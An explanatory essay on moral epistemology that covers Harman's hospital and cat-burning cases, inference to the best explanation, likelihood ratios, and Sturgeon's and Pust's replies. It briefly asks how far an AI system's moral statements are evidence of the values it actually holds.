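# Moral Judgements as Evidence for Moral Principles, and AI Systems' Statements as Evidence of Their Values

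## Testing a moral principle against cases

A moral principle is a general claim about what makes acts or states of affairs right, wrong, good or bad. Moral philosophers often test a principle by working out what it implies about a particular case and comparing that with the moral judgement they make when they consider the case directly. A moral judgement is someone's verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad. The method resembles testing a scientific theory against observations, though philosophers disagree about how close the resemblance is. This disagreement is part of moral epistemology, the study of whether and how anyone can know moral truths. A similar disagreement arises in research on artificial intelligence, where people ask AI systems moral questions and try to infer the systems' values from the answers.

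The philosopher Gilbert Harman sets out the problem in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He begins with the principle that we should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead.

### The two hospital cases

Suppose you are an emergency room doctor and six accident victims arrive. All six may die, and one is in much worse condition than the rest. You can just barely save him if you devote all your resources to him, but then the other five will die. If you leave him, you can save the five. It seems right to save the five, and the principle implies the same.

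Now suppose five of your patients are dying and each needs a different organ. A healthy man whose tissue matches theirs has come in for routine tests. You could save all five by cutting him up and sharing out his organs, but if you do nothing, he will go home and they will die. The choice is again between one death and five, so the principle implies that you should cut him up. Harman thinks that you surely must not, and that the principle has therefore failed a test.

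The principle contains the word "always", so one counterexample is enough to refute it, provided the judgement about the counterexample is correct. The emergency room supports the principle much less strongly than Room 306 counts against it, because many other principles also imply that the doctor should save the five. One of them, "Save as many as you can without killing anyone", also fits the judgement about Room 306. The two cases hold the number of deaths fixed and vary how the one person dies. But the accident victim is already dying and the man in Room 306 is not, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

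When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, Harman writes, people in ethics as in science sometimes keep the judgement and change the theory, and sometimes keep the theory and attribute the judgement to error or bias. A utilitarian who thinks that one ought to do whatever satisfies the most interests can say that the doctor should operate and that our horror at the idea is a mistake. She might also argue that a real hospital that did this would frighten sick people away, so people who judge the case may be reacting to deaths that the story leaves out. Philosophers who adjust principles and judgements to one another until they cohere call the result reflective equilibrium.

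### What kind of test this is

These results come from thought experiments, in which a person compares an explicit principle with her feelings about imagined examples. Harman points out that physicists do something similar. When a physicist asks what would happen in an imagined set-up, she consults a "sense" of how things behave, which she has acquired through long work with current theory.

However, her sense of the answer rests on theories that other physicists have tested in real experiments, and if she doubts the answer she can build the apparatus and check. The moral sense behind the verdict on Room 306 also came from somewhere, perhaps from upbringing, but it is much less clear what would count as a comparable test.

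The closest thing ethics has to an observation is what Harman calls moral observation, a moral judgement that someone forms directly on perceiving something, without conscious reasoning. His example is a person who turns a corner, finds children setting fire to a cat, and sees at once that it is wrong. Such judgements can agree or conflict with the principles a person professes.

### All observation depends on background belief

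The passer-by may well see only the fire and the animal, with her moral beliefs supplying the rest. This is not a special objection to ethics, because other observations also depend on what the observer already believes. Harman notes that seeing a child as a child requires some grasp of the stages of human life, and that the concept of burning is empty without its links to heat, smoke and destruction. In 1958 the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking, in a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011). The same post quotes Thomas Kuhn, who held that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see.

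Instrument readings also depend on assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses the example of a thermometer. A reading supports a claim about a patient's temperature only if thermometers of that kind, used in that way, do indicate temperature. This holds even if the nurse has never thought about it. The dependence does no harm if the assumption is true, and without some such assumption the nurse could not infer anything about the patient's temperature from the reading.

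Harman accepts all of this. The handout on his chapter in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* stresses that he allows that there are moral observations and that scientists also rely on background beliefs, so his contrast between ethics and science has to lie elsewhere. Some of his opponents go further and argue that, because all observation is so theory-laden, there is no real contrast between the observations that support biology and those that support a moral theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005).

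That conclusion is premature, as an episode from early nuclear physics shows. Ernest Rutherford's and Hans Pettersson's laboratories both investigated whether certain elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers watched a screen for the faint flashes that particles make when they strike it. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and some other elements, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Pettersson's laboratory to check. While the assistants watched the screen, he switched, without their knowing, between normal running and a condition in which no particle could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, which discredited their data.

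The reports were poor evidence because they hardly changed when the particles were absent. Theory-dependence was not the problem, since observers in both laboratories relied on background theory to count a flash as a particle. An observation can depend on any amount of prior belief and still be good evidence, as long as it also responds to what it is supposed to be about.

### What a moral judgement might respond to

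Everyone agreed on what the reports of the flashes ought to track, but philosophers disagree about whether there is anything for moral judgements to track.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, says that general agreement does not make an act right, just as it does not make a bomb safe. So a careful and honest person can still get the answer wrong. Some philosophers use a weaker definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a realist need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, though some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought. A moral judgement is most like a measurement on Dancy's version, because there is a fact that the judge can get right or wrong.

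Nihilism is the view that there are no moral facts, truths or knowledge. Harman distinguishes an extreme form from a moderate one. The extreme nihilist thinks morality is an illusion and nothing is ever right or wrong. Philosophers now usually call this error theory, since it treats moral claims as failed attempts to state facts. The moderate nihilist thinks moral judgements express feelings or issue something like commands, and are not attempts to state facts. On this view, which is close to what philosophers now call expressivism, calling the operation wrong is more like exclaiming "Alas!" than giving a diagnosis.

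Relativism is the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some moral outlook. Two people who quarrel over Room 306 may then be talking past each other, and both may be right once we understand what each is claiming. (This makes relativism hard to place. It allows moral truths, so it can pass the thin definition of realism, but it fails Dancy's.)

People can compare principles with cases whichever of these views is correct, but what they learn will differ. A realist may learn from the clash over Room 306 that the principle is false. An expressivist learns that the attitude she expresses in the principle does not fit her attitude to the case, and a relativist learns something about what his own outlook implies. An error theorist thinks the principle and the verdict are both untrue, but she can still notice that they are inconsistent.

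### Inference to the best explanation

Chadwick's check depended on what explained the assistants' reports. Inference to the best explanation generalises this idea, in that we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than competing hypotheses do. Harman seems to have coined the name in a 1965 article. His definition in that article, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds that we must be able to reject the competing hypotheses before drawing the conclusion.

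The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. You know that Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship. Someone tells you she has just seen them jogging together, and you conclude that they are friends again because that would best explain the jogging. The conclusion doesn't follow logically from what you know, and you have no statistics on joggers to support it. If you then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, the inference weakens, although nothing you knew before has turned out false.

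Scientists reason this way too. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, rather than blaming the theory. Observers soon found the planet, Neptune.

The method has a known weakness, which Bas van Fraassen called the problem of "the best of a bad lot". The chosen hypothesis is only the best of those that somebody has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Some defenders reply that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right, but they have no agreed standard for what counts as good enough.

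### The likelihood ratio

Comparing explanations tells you which way the evidence points without telling you how far. For that, the usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it, where *H* is the hypothesis and *E* the evidence:

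$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

In words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

We can put invented numbers on the Tim and Harry example. Before you hear about the jogging, you think there is a 20% chance that they have made up, which is odds of 1 to 4. You think there is a 30% chance that someone would see them running together this month if they have made up, and a 3% chance if they have not. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 3, or 10, so the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. The business partnership makes the jogging weaker evidence, because two estranged partners with accounts to settle might well talk them over on a run. You therefore raise the 3% to 15% and leave the 30% alone. The ratio falls to 2, so the odds become 2 to 4, a probability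 of about 33%. If the partners would run together just as often whether or not they had made up, the ratio would be 1, and seeing them together would not change the probability that they are friends again.

For a medical test, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the rate of positives among people who have the disease divided by the rate among people who do not. Chadwick in effect measured the same ratio for Pettersson's assistants and found it close to 1.

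A high likelihood ratio can still leave a hypothesis unlikely if its starting odds were low enough. The ratio also depends on background claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates this with a medical case, in which a white-cell count bears on a diagnosis only given some account of how each disorder affects white cells. This is the theory-dependence of observation again, but in this form people can say exactly which assumption they dispute.

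Explanation does not appear in the formula. Peter Lipton thought that judgements about what explains what should help to set the probabilities that go into it. Other philosophers think the probabilities can be set without such judgements.

### Evidence about morality and evidence about the judge

Suppose a nurse hears of the plan for Room 306 and immediately judges that it would be wrong. Her judgement could be evidence that the operation would be wrong. It could also be evidence for a different hypothesis, that she has a settled objection to killing one patient to save others.

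The hypothesis about the nurse is fairly easy to test. People who have such an objection will nearly always judge as she did, and people who lack it will do so less often, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1. To test the hypothesis about the operation, we need to know how likely she would have been to make the same judgement if the operation were permissible. Chadwick could block the particles and see whether the reports continued, but nobody can remove the wrongness of an act, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the nurse still objects. Harman argues that such judgements are evidence only about the person who makes them. Whether or not he is right, the two hypotheses need separate arguments, because a judgement can be excellent evidence of what someone values without being evidence of what is valuable.

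When we trust what someone tells us, we ordinarily treat his statement as evidence that he believes it, and his belief as evidence that it is true. Jonathan Adler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that the best explanation of why an informant asserts something is normally that he believes it, for responsible reasons, and intends his hearer to believe it too. When a person gives a moral verdict, we seldom doubt that he believes it, unless he has some reason to lie. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether his believing it is any evidence that it is true.

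An AI system's moral statement raises an earlier doubt, about whether the system has the value it states. Developers train a language model on text to continue text, and usually train it further to act as an assistant. If asked about Room 306, the model may well answer that the doctor must not operate. That answer could come from a stable disposition against sacrificing one person for others, which would also guide what the model did in other situations. It could equally come from training text containing many discussions of transplant cases that reach this verdict, or from how the user worded the question. We can investigate which explanation is best without first deciding whether moral realism is true. This requires the same comparison that Chadwick made, between how often the answer appears when the value is present and how often it appears when the value is absent.

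## Harman's argument that moral judgements are evidence only about the judge

Harman bases his argument on a comparison between two people who see something and immediately form an opinion about it. A physicist watching a cloud chamber, a sealed container of vapour in which a passing charged particle leaves a trail of droplets, sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by sees children burning a cat and thinks, "That's wrong." Neither reasons consciously, and both rely on background beliefs. *Ethics and observation* argues that the two cases differ in what we have to assume to explain why each person had the thought.

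### The physicist and the passer-by

Part of the explanation of the physicist's thought is about the physicist. He accepts a theory that mentions protons and has beliefs about his apparatus, and without these he would have seen a white streak and nothing more. But he had the same theory and the same beliefs a minute earlier, when he was looking at an empty chamber and had no such thought. To explain why he had it when he did, it is reasonable to suppose that a proton really went through the chamber and caused the trail. If his state of mind would have explained the thought equally well without any proton, Harman says, the thought would not have been evidence for a proton. (This was the trouble with the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported.)

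For the thought to support the physicist's theory, the theory must also explain the proton's presence better than competing theories do.

We also need to mention the passer-by's state of mind to explain her thought. She has moral principles, perhaps ones she could not put into words, and a moral sensibility that she may owe to her upbringing. We probably also need to suppose that the children really are burning a cat and that she sees them do it, to explain why she had the thought when she did. Harman thinks this explanation is complete, and that adding that burning the cat really is wrong would explain nothing more about her thought. He takes the same view of our immediate judgement that the doctor must not cut up the man in Room 306.

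Harman concludes that the passer-by's judgement is evidence only about her and her moral sensibility. This slightly overstates his position, because her judgement is also fairly good evidence that a cat is on fire. His explanation of her judgement includes the children and the petrol, so he can hardly deny this. He objects only to the further inference from her judgement to the wrongness of the act.

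### Where the chain breaks

Harman describes the two cases as chains of explanation. If an arrow means "helps to explain", the physicist's chain is unbroken from the theory to the thought:

- physical theory → proton → vapour trail → light reaching the eye → "There goes a proton"

The passer-by's case gives two shorter chains:

- moral principle → wrongness of burning the cat
- children burning the cat → light reaching the eye → "That's wrong"

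The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong may well explain why burning the cat is wrong. But the wrongness doesn't seem to explain why the children burn the cat, and Harman sees no way for it to affect anyone's eyes. So nothing connects the principle, or the wrongness, to the passer-by's thought.

Harman considers the possibility that the children are perverse and burn the cat simply "because it is wrong". The wrongness would then explain the act, and the act explains what the passer-by sees. He replies that the children are moved by their belief that the act is wrong, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose a boy has learned from his grandmother that it is wrong to whistle on Sundays, and he whistles on Sunday out of defiance. His belief fully explains the whistling, though most of us think there is nothing wrong with whistling on Sundays. If a false belief can fully explain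 his act, it is hard to see why the children's belief would have to be true to explain theirs.

### The judging and the content judged

Harman's argument depends on distinguishing two senses of "observation". The passer-by's observation may be the event of her thinking that the act is wrong, or it may be what she thinks, that the act is wrong. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, calls these "judgings" and "judgeds".

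Moral principles can explain the content of a moral judgement. If burning the cat is wrong, the principle about unnecessary suffering explains why, and in that sense the act's wrongness is evidence for the principle. Harman accepts this, and it is how Room 306 counts against the principle of always saving the greater number. But testing a principle this way assumes that the judgement about the case is true. Someone who doubts the judgement will want a reason to accept it, and he doesn't get one from being told that a principle would explain the act's wrongness if the act were wrong. The passer-by can also offer him the fact that she judged the act wrong, but the principle doesn't help to explain why she made that judgement.

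In both fields, an observer can also use theory to draw a conclusion from evidence. Given the moral principle, seeing what the children do is evidence that they are doing wrong, just as, given the physics, seeing the trail is evidence of a proton. The difference Harman cares about is that, in physics, the fact that the physicist made the observation is itself evidence for the theory.

Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, works this out in more detail, openly revising Harman's argument. Suppose some physicists want to test the claim that the atoms of a certain gas emit protons under certain conditions. One of them, John, already believes a more general law from which the claim follows. He sees that the gas is in the right conditions and reports that its atoms are emitting protons. John has compared the claim only with another of his own beliefs, not with the world.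 A colleague who doubts the claim can fairly answer that this gas must be an exception to John's law. A vapour trail could persuade the colleague, provided he agrees that protons cause such trails, because the trail is an effect of the protons and a separate fact from the gas being in those conditions.

Viggiano suggests that in ethics we are always in John's position. We recognise that an act is wrong by noticing the features that make it wrong, such as its being an act of torture, and we have no separate effect of its wrongness to look for. The passer-by, for example, thinks the act wrong because she sees an animal in pain for no good reason. A man who thinks that the pain of animals doesn't matter could stand beside her, see everything she sees, and object that she has only applied her principle. Viggiano doesn't find the argument persuasive in the end, but thinks it sets a fair test for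 anyone who holds that we know moral facts in much the way we know scientific ones.

### Ethics and mathematics

Harman allows that a respectable hypothesis may be tested only indirectly, as some claims about black holes must be, since no signal comes out of a black hole. Mathematics looks like a harder case for him. Nobody can perceive the number 12 or be in causal contact with it, so numbers, like wrongness, can't affect our eyes. If moral principles were confirmed in whatever way "5 + 7 = 12" is, this lack of causal contact might not matter.

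His answer is that mathematics helps to explain observations of other things. Suppose a detector counts five particles in the morning and seven in the afternoon, and in the evening a physicist reads a total of twelve. An explanation of her reading will mention the particles and the wiring, and it will also use the fact that five and seven make twelve. Scientists appeal to mathematics in this way all the time, and since Harman thinks an observation is evidence for whatever best explains it, their observations give mathematics indirect support. He thinks that we never need purely moral assumptions for such a purpose. (Some of his critics have since used the comparison with mathematics against him.)

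The mathematical case also shows that Harman's argument is not limited to moral observations. We could have reason to believe in a moral fact because it explained any observation, even one with no moral content, just as we have reason to believe in arithmetic because it explains what the physicist reads on a dial. *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a Harvard lecture handout, makes this point and concludes that the emphasis on moral observation is misleading. Harman counts any belief that comes directly from perception as an observation, so a person can "observe" something false. A moral fact that explained someone's belief about an imagined case would also meet his challenge, although nobody perceives an imagined case. Room 306 is an imagined case, so as Pust notes, our judgement about it is not strictly an observation by Harman's definition. Harman's claim therefore has to be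 that moral facts do not explain any non-moral fact, whether or not that fact is somebody's moral observation.

### The argument in two premises

Pust's version of the argument has this breadth, since it concerns all of a person's judgements. It has two premises:

1. Apart from claims reporting that she has made certain judgements, a person is justified in believing only what is part of the best explanation of her making the judgements she makes.
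2. Moral claims are not part of the best explanation of her making the judgements she makes.

It follows that she is not justified in believing any moral claim.

The exception at the start of the first premise is necessary. If every belief had to be justified by what it explains, the first beliefs would need something to explain, and here that is the bare fact that she has made these judgements. Pust adds that Harman doesn't mention the exception and could have been more explicit about the general principle. The first premise is about belief in general and only the second is about ethics, so a person who accepts the first must apply it to her beliefs about protons, numbers and everything else.

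In the handout's version of the argument, a non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation. No non-moral fact entails a moral one, and no moral fact explains a non-moral one, so we cannot have evidence for any moral fact. The handout concludes that there are no moral facts, but this doesn't follow. We have no evidence of what most people ate on a given day in the year 1200, but there are still facts about what they ate. The argument needs a further premise about when a lack of evidence for something should make us disbelieve it.

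Pust's conclusion avoids this gap because it concerns only what we are justified in believing. A moral realist could accept it and still say that there are moral facts, but that we have no idea what they are. Harman counts the failure of moral facts to explain anything as a ground for nihilism, since what doesn't exist can't explain anything, but he doesn't treat it as a proof. He also points out that moderate nihilists would never have expected moral judgements to explain observations.

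Harman's argument differs from a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief loses its support because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* treats the two separately, along with a further challenge to realists to explain how our moral beliefs could be reliable. Harman argues that once we have mentioned the passer-by's upbringing, we don't need the act's wrongness to explain the judgement. His argument doesn't depend on any fault in the upbringing, which may have been excellent.

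### The asymmetry in numbers

We can restate the contrast with likelihood ratios, using invented numbers. Suppose the physicist has a 90% chance of thinking "There goes a proton" during a given minute if a proton passes, and a 2% chance if none does. The likelihood ratio is then 45. If we began with a 20% probability that a proton would pass, or odds of 1 to 4, his thought raises the odds to 45 to 4, a probability of about 92%. His training and theory are the same in both cases, yet his thought still depends heavily on whether a proton passes.

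Suppose the passer-by grew up among people who hate cruelty to animals, and that she has a clear view of the children. Given her upbringing and what she sees, say there is a 98% chance that she will judge the act wrong if it is wrong. Harman in effect claims that the chance is also 98% if the act is not wrong. The ratio of these two chances is then 1, so her judgement does not change the probability that the act is wrong.

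The same judgement can be strong evidence about her. Suppose we know nothing of her upbringing, and that people with a settled objection to cruelty judge such an act wrong 98% of the time, while people without one do so 14% of the time. The first rate is 7 times the second, so her judgement raises the odds that she has the objection from even to 7 to 1, or about 88%. Harman accepts this result. As Pust notes, he explicitly allows moral intuitions to be evidence for a psychology of moral judgement.

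In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo uses similar calculations for a person who trusts a moral intuition and then learns where it came from. This person is initially 50% confident in some moral claim. She thinks she would have the intuition 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so having it raises her confidence to 90%. If she then learns that its causes would have produced it equally often whether or not the claim was true, her confidence should return to 50%. But if she learns only that she would have had the intuition 50% of the time, rather than 10%, if the claim were false, her confidence should fall to 64%. An account of a judgement's causes can therefore weaken the evidence without destroying it. Harman needs the two probabilities to be equal, or very nearly so, and "upbringing had a lot to do with it" is too weak a claim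 to show that they are.

Nobody has measured the second 98%, and it isn't clear how anyone could. Most philosophers hold that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a thesis called supervenience. If they are right and burning this cat is wrong, then it is wrong in every possible situation where the children do exactly the same thing for the same reasons. So the 98% cannot be how often a certain judgement occurs in situations where the same act is not wrong, because there are none. Yeo answers that the probabilities can measure how confident we should be, given our uncertainty about the moral truth. That seems reasonable, since people also assign probabilities to unproved theorems, but it leaves the figure open to argument.

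What we hold fixed also matters a great deal. I held the act fixed above, as Harman does, and varied only its wrongness. If we let the act vary too, then in the case where the children are doing nothing wrong, they might be washing the cat, and the passer-by would be much less likely to object. Nicholas Sturgeon's reply to Harman starts from this possibility.

Even a ratio above 1 might not satisfy Harman, because he requires the moral fact to help explain the judgement, and one fact can make another more probable without explaining it. McGrath (2021) objects to this requirement in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*. She holds that observation could confirm moral claims even if moral facts cause nothing.

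### What Harman takes back

In his second chapter, Harman turns the point about observation into an argument for nihilism, but he does not accept the argument as it stands. The argument assumes that a type of hypothesis can have evidence in its favour only if hypotheses of that type sometimes help to explain an observation. He thinks this assumption is too strong, and he gives hypotheses about the average American as a counterexample.

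The claim that the average American citizen owns 0.8 of a car explains nothing about the cars on any particular driveway. But we can check whether it is true by dividing the number of cars that citizens own by the number of citizens. A fact about the average American is definable in terms of facts about actual Americans, and those do help to explain what we see. Moral facts might likewise explain no observations themselves but reduce to other facts that do. Pust's first premise doesn't allow for this possibility, so it would need an extra clause.

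Harman's other example is colour. We may one day explain everything about colour perception by describing the surfaces of objects, the light they reflect, and the eyes and nervous systems of observers, without saying that anything is red. We would then conclude that facts about colour are not additional to the physical and psychological facts, rather than that nothing is red.

### Reducing "ought" to functions and interests

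The reduction Harman examines most closely begins with what makes something good of its kind. A knife is for cutting and a heart is for pumping blood, so a good knife cuts well and a good heart pumps without faltering. Whether a particular heart is a good one is a question of fact. "Ought" and "wrong" can be used in the same way, since a knife ought to be sharp and there is something wrong with a heart that falters. A thing with no function may still answer to people's interests. A good meal may be a nourishing one or a tasty one, depending on which interest we have in mind. Roles work similarly, so a thief, as a thief, ought to wear gloves. Harman generalises from these cases that a person ought to do something if and only if doing it would answer to the relevant interests.

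Harman's example of a watch shows how this could help. The goodness of a watch may not explain anything its owner observes. But the fact that it keeps accurate time explains why it continues to agree with the time announcements on the radio. Perhaps its goodness consists in facts like that. If wrongness likewise consisted in facts about interests, we could have evidence about it.

In Room 306, however, the interests conflict. Five patients have an interest in the operation and one has an interest in its not happening, and we want to know what the doctor ought to do, taking all six into account. Harman points out that this problem isn't unique to ethics. A heavy waterproof watch is better than an elegant one for diving and worse for a party, and there may be no answer to which is the better watch. He attributes much of this to vague standards. He says a question can be factual even when its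 standards are vague, as when we ask whether a door that is ajar is open or shut.

The comparison with watches gives Harman only limited help. We can settle the argument about the watches by asking what the watch is for, but no similar question settles what the doctor should do, because the doctor has to decide all things considered. Harman says that one watch may be clearly better than another even when we can't specify the interests that make it so, and he thinks the fact about Room 306 could be like that. He may be right, but a reduction that nobody can state is difficult to test.

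One way to make it precise would be to redefine "ought" so that we ought to do whatever satisfies the most interests. Under that definition, the doctor ought to cut the man up. Harman finds this intelligible but warns that someone who redefines the word may slip back into its old sense. It would be more honest to drop moral words and talk only about what satisfies the most interests, but he says that doing so gives up morality in the ordinary sense, which is extreme nihilism.

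Harman also rejects the open question argument, which is meant to show that no reduction can work. According to this argument, whatever natural features we say an act has, it remains an open question whether anyone ought to do it, so being what one ought to do can't be the same thing as having those features. Harman replies that a person who knows no chemistry can wonder whether water is H₂O, even though it is. At most, the argument shows that "ought" doesn't mean the same as any description in natural terms, and to show even that, one would have to show that the question really is open for every such description.

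### Why ethics is still a problem

Harman leaves room for moral facts, but he doesn't think that comparing them to facts about the average American or colour gives us much reason to believe in them. We accept facts about the average American, although they explain no observations, because we can define them exactly. We can't define colours exactly in physical terms, but we constantly mention them when we explain what people see. For example, we say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, and describing surfaces instead would complicate the explanation for no benefit. Harman argues that moral facts have neither advantage, because nobody can define them precisely in natural terms and it always seems more accurate to explain people's moral observations by their moral views than by what is actually right or wrong. He concludes that it "remains problematic" whether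 we have any reason to suppose that there are moral facts, which is much milder than Pust's conclusion that no moral belief is justified.

Harman was not himself a nihilist. The abstract *naturalism absolutism relativism* quotes a later essay in which he says it had always seemed obvious to him that morality arises from some sort of convention among people, and that different people arrive at different conventions. On that view, there can be moral truths but no basic moral demands that apply to everyone.

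Harman's contrast with colour depends on the claim that, in practice, citing the actual rightness or wrongness of an act never improves our explanations of what people think or do. In the chapter, he supports this mainly with the examples of the cat and Room 306. Historians and biographers offer other kinds of explanation, some of which seem to cite injustice or depravity as causes.

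## Do moral facts explain moral judgements?

In "Moral Explanations" (1984), the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon argues that Harman's second premise is false, because moral facts do help to explain what people think and do. He agrees with Harman that the explanatory role of our beliefs matters to whether we are justified in holding them. He assumes that there are moral facts, without trying to prove it from scratch, and asks whether they would then explain anything.

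This is a fair way to answer Harman, who argued that even if burning the cat were wrong, its wrongness would add nothing to the explanation of the passer-by's thought. The handout on Sturgeon from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that Harman has to claim that an explanation citing moral facts is never better than one that leaves them out. It isn't enough that we *can* explain the passer-by's thought without mentioning wrongness, since with enough ingenuity we could explain the physicist's thought without mentioning protons.

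### Sturgeon's test

Sturgeon starts with a test of irrelevance. If an assumption is irrelevant to why an event happened, then the event would still have happened, and we could have explained it just as well, if the assumption had been false. The colour of a keycard is irrelevant to why it opened a door, because a card of another colour with the same magnetic strip would have opened it too. It follows that an assumption is relevant if the event would not have happened had the assumption been false. The magnetic strip is relevant because the card would not have opened the door without it.

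Sturgeon applies the test to Hitler. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the extermination of the Jews, and we would probably not have called him depraved. His depravity is therefore relevant to what he did and, through his actions, to what we think of him.

Another of Sturgeon's examples is the growth of anti-slavery feeling. Slavery is very old, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon's explanation, which Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) quotes, is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms of it in Latin America. On his account, opposition would have grown more slowly if it had been less bad. Historians could overturn this claim by finding that the difference was smaller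 than Sturgeon supposed, or that religious change better explains the timing. Sturgeon can welcome that possibility, since a claim that evidence could defeat looks like a real explanation. But a sceptic will notice that the historians would be investigating how slaves were treated, without looking separately for the badness.

He treats Harman's example the same way. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, the passer-by would not have thought they were.

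Whether this is true depends on the passer-by. Suppose she hates children and assumes that any child having fun must be misbehaving. She would then have disapproved whatever they were doing, and the wrongness of what they did would not have affected her judgement. *Expressivist Explanations* (Sinclair, 2012) gives a subtler case. Suppose that burning cats is wrong because it causes unnecessary pain, but a man called Gilbert thinks it wrong because scripture forbids it. If fire did cats no harm, burning them would be permissible, but Gilbert would still condemn it. His judgement is correct, but it doesn't depend on what makes the act wrong. So the test can give different results for people who make the same judgement, and we need to know about the person to apply it.

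### Two readings of "if it had not been wrong"

To apply the test to the cat example, we have to imagine that the children are not doing wrong. We could imagine them doing something else, such as petting the cat. Or we could imagine them burning it exactly as they did, for the same reasons and with the same pain, but suppose that this isn't wrong. Sturgeon thinks the first reading is the natural one, because of supervenience. If moral differences always come with non-moral ones, we can't remove an act's wrongness without changing something else about it.

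Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, state the usual version of the thesis, called strong supervenience, as follows:

$$(\forall F \in M)(\forall x)\,\big[Fx \rightarrow (\exists G \in N)\,(Gx \wedge \Box(\forall y)(Gy \rightarrow Fy))\big]$$

Here *M* is the family of moral properties, *N* is the family of natural properties, and the box means "necessarily". If anything has a moral property *F*, then it also has some natural property *G*, perhaps a very complicated one, and anything with *G* must have *F*. For example, if an act is wrong, then it has some natural description that fits only wrong acts in every possible situation.

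Sturgeon needs this strong version. Weak supervenience is only the claim that, within any one possible world, things with the same natural properties have the same moral properties. It therefore allows a world in which the children act exactly as they did but cruelty of this kind is never wrong. A few philosophers have recently questioned strong supervenience, but Fogal and Risberg think that rejecting it counts against any theory.

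The strength of the passer-by's judgement as evidence depends on which reading we choose. Suppose again that she has a 98% chance of judging the act wrong if it is wrong. On Sturgeon's reading, we compare this with her chance of objecting when the children are doing something harmless with the cat, which might be 2%. The likelihood ratio is then 49. If we hold the act fixed, as Harman does, the ratio is 1.

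### The comparison with physics

Sturgeon admits that Harman may have intended the reading that holds the act fixed. He also admits that he relied on a moral assumption when he said that Hitler would have acted differently if he had not been depraved. The assumption is that only a depraved person would order the murder of millions and start a world war. It isn't very controversial, but if we imagine Hitler doing all this without being depraved, we are imagining that the assumption is false. If our moral assumptions were that badly mistaken, we might well go on calling him depraved when he wasn't.

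Sturgeon replies that physics is in the same position. The physicist assumes that a certain kind of trail indicates a proton. If that assumption were badly mistaken, he would still think "There goes a proton" when he saw the trail, although no proton was there. If a trail of the right kind gives him a 95% chance of having the thought, that chance is the same whether or not such trails have anything to do with protons, so the ratio is again 1. Field (2010) mentions a real case, in which chemists took certain phenomena as signs of a substance called phlogiston and kept finding it where their theory predicted it, though there is no such substance.

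Sturgeon concludes that moral and physical facts both pass the test if we trust our background theories, and both fail if we suppose those theories are wildly wrong. As Field notes, Harman could accept that both fail, but he would then lose the contrast between ethics and science that he set out to establish.

Sturgeon seems right that no single observation can vindicate the theory we use to interpret it. But physicists can also use other kinds of observation. If a trail belongs to a proton, it should bend in a particular way in a magnetic field, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the physicist's assumption. Phlogiston theory got into trouble because metals become heavier when they burn, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Ethics would need similar checks for the comparison to hold fully. Sturgeon's historical examples could be seen as an attempt to provide them,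 since a view about which people are depraved does lead us to expect certain conduct. His answer to Harman therefore depends on whether those examples are genuine moral explanations, as well as on the comparison with physics.

### Holding the act fixed

Pust argues that Sturgeon has chosen the wrong reading. The passer-by's most basic judgement, that *what the children are doing* is wrong, is about a particular act. To ask whether the act's wrongness matters to her judgement, we should keep the act the same and suppose that it isn't wrong. But given strong supervenience, we would then be asking what she would have thought in an impossible situation.

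David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed a standard account of such conditionals, on which any conditional that begins with an impossible supposition is trivially true. It would then be trivially true that if this act had not been wrong, she would not have thought it wrong, and also that if 5 and 7 had not made 12, she would not have thought it wrong. Sturgeon's test would make every necessary truth relevant to everything that happens. Pust therefore restricts the test to claims that could have been false, so it no longer applies to the wrongness of this particular act.

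The difficulty is greater for imagined cases. When we judge that the doctor must not cut up the man in Room 306, we are judging an act that exists only in a description. If we changed the story so that the man had already died and left his organs to the hospital, we would probably approve of the operation. Pust objects that this shows how we would judge a different act, when the question was about the original one.

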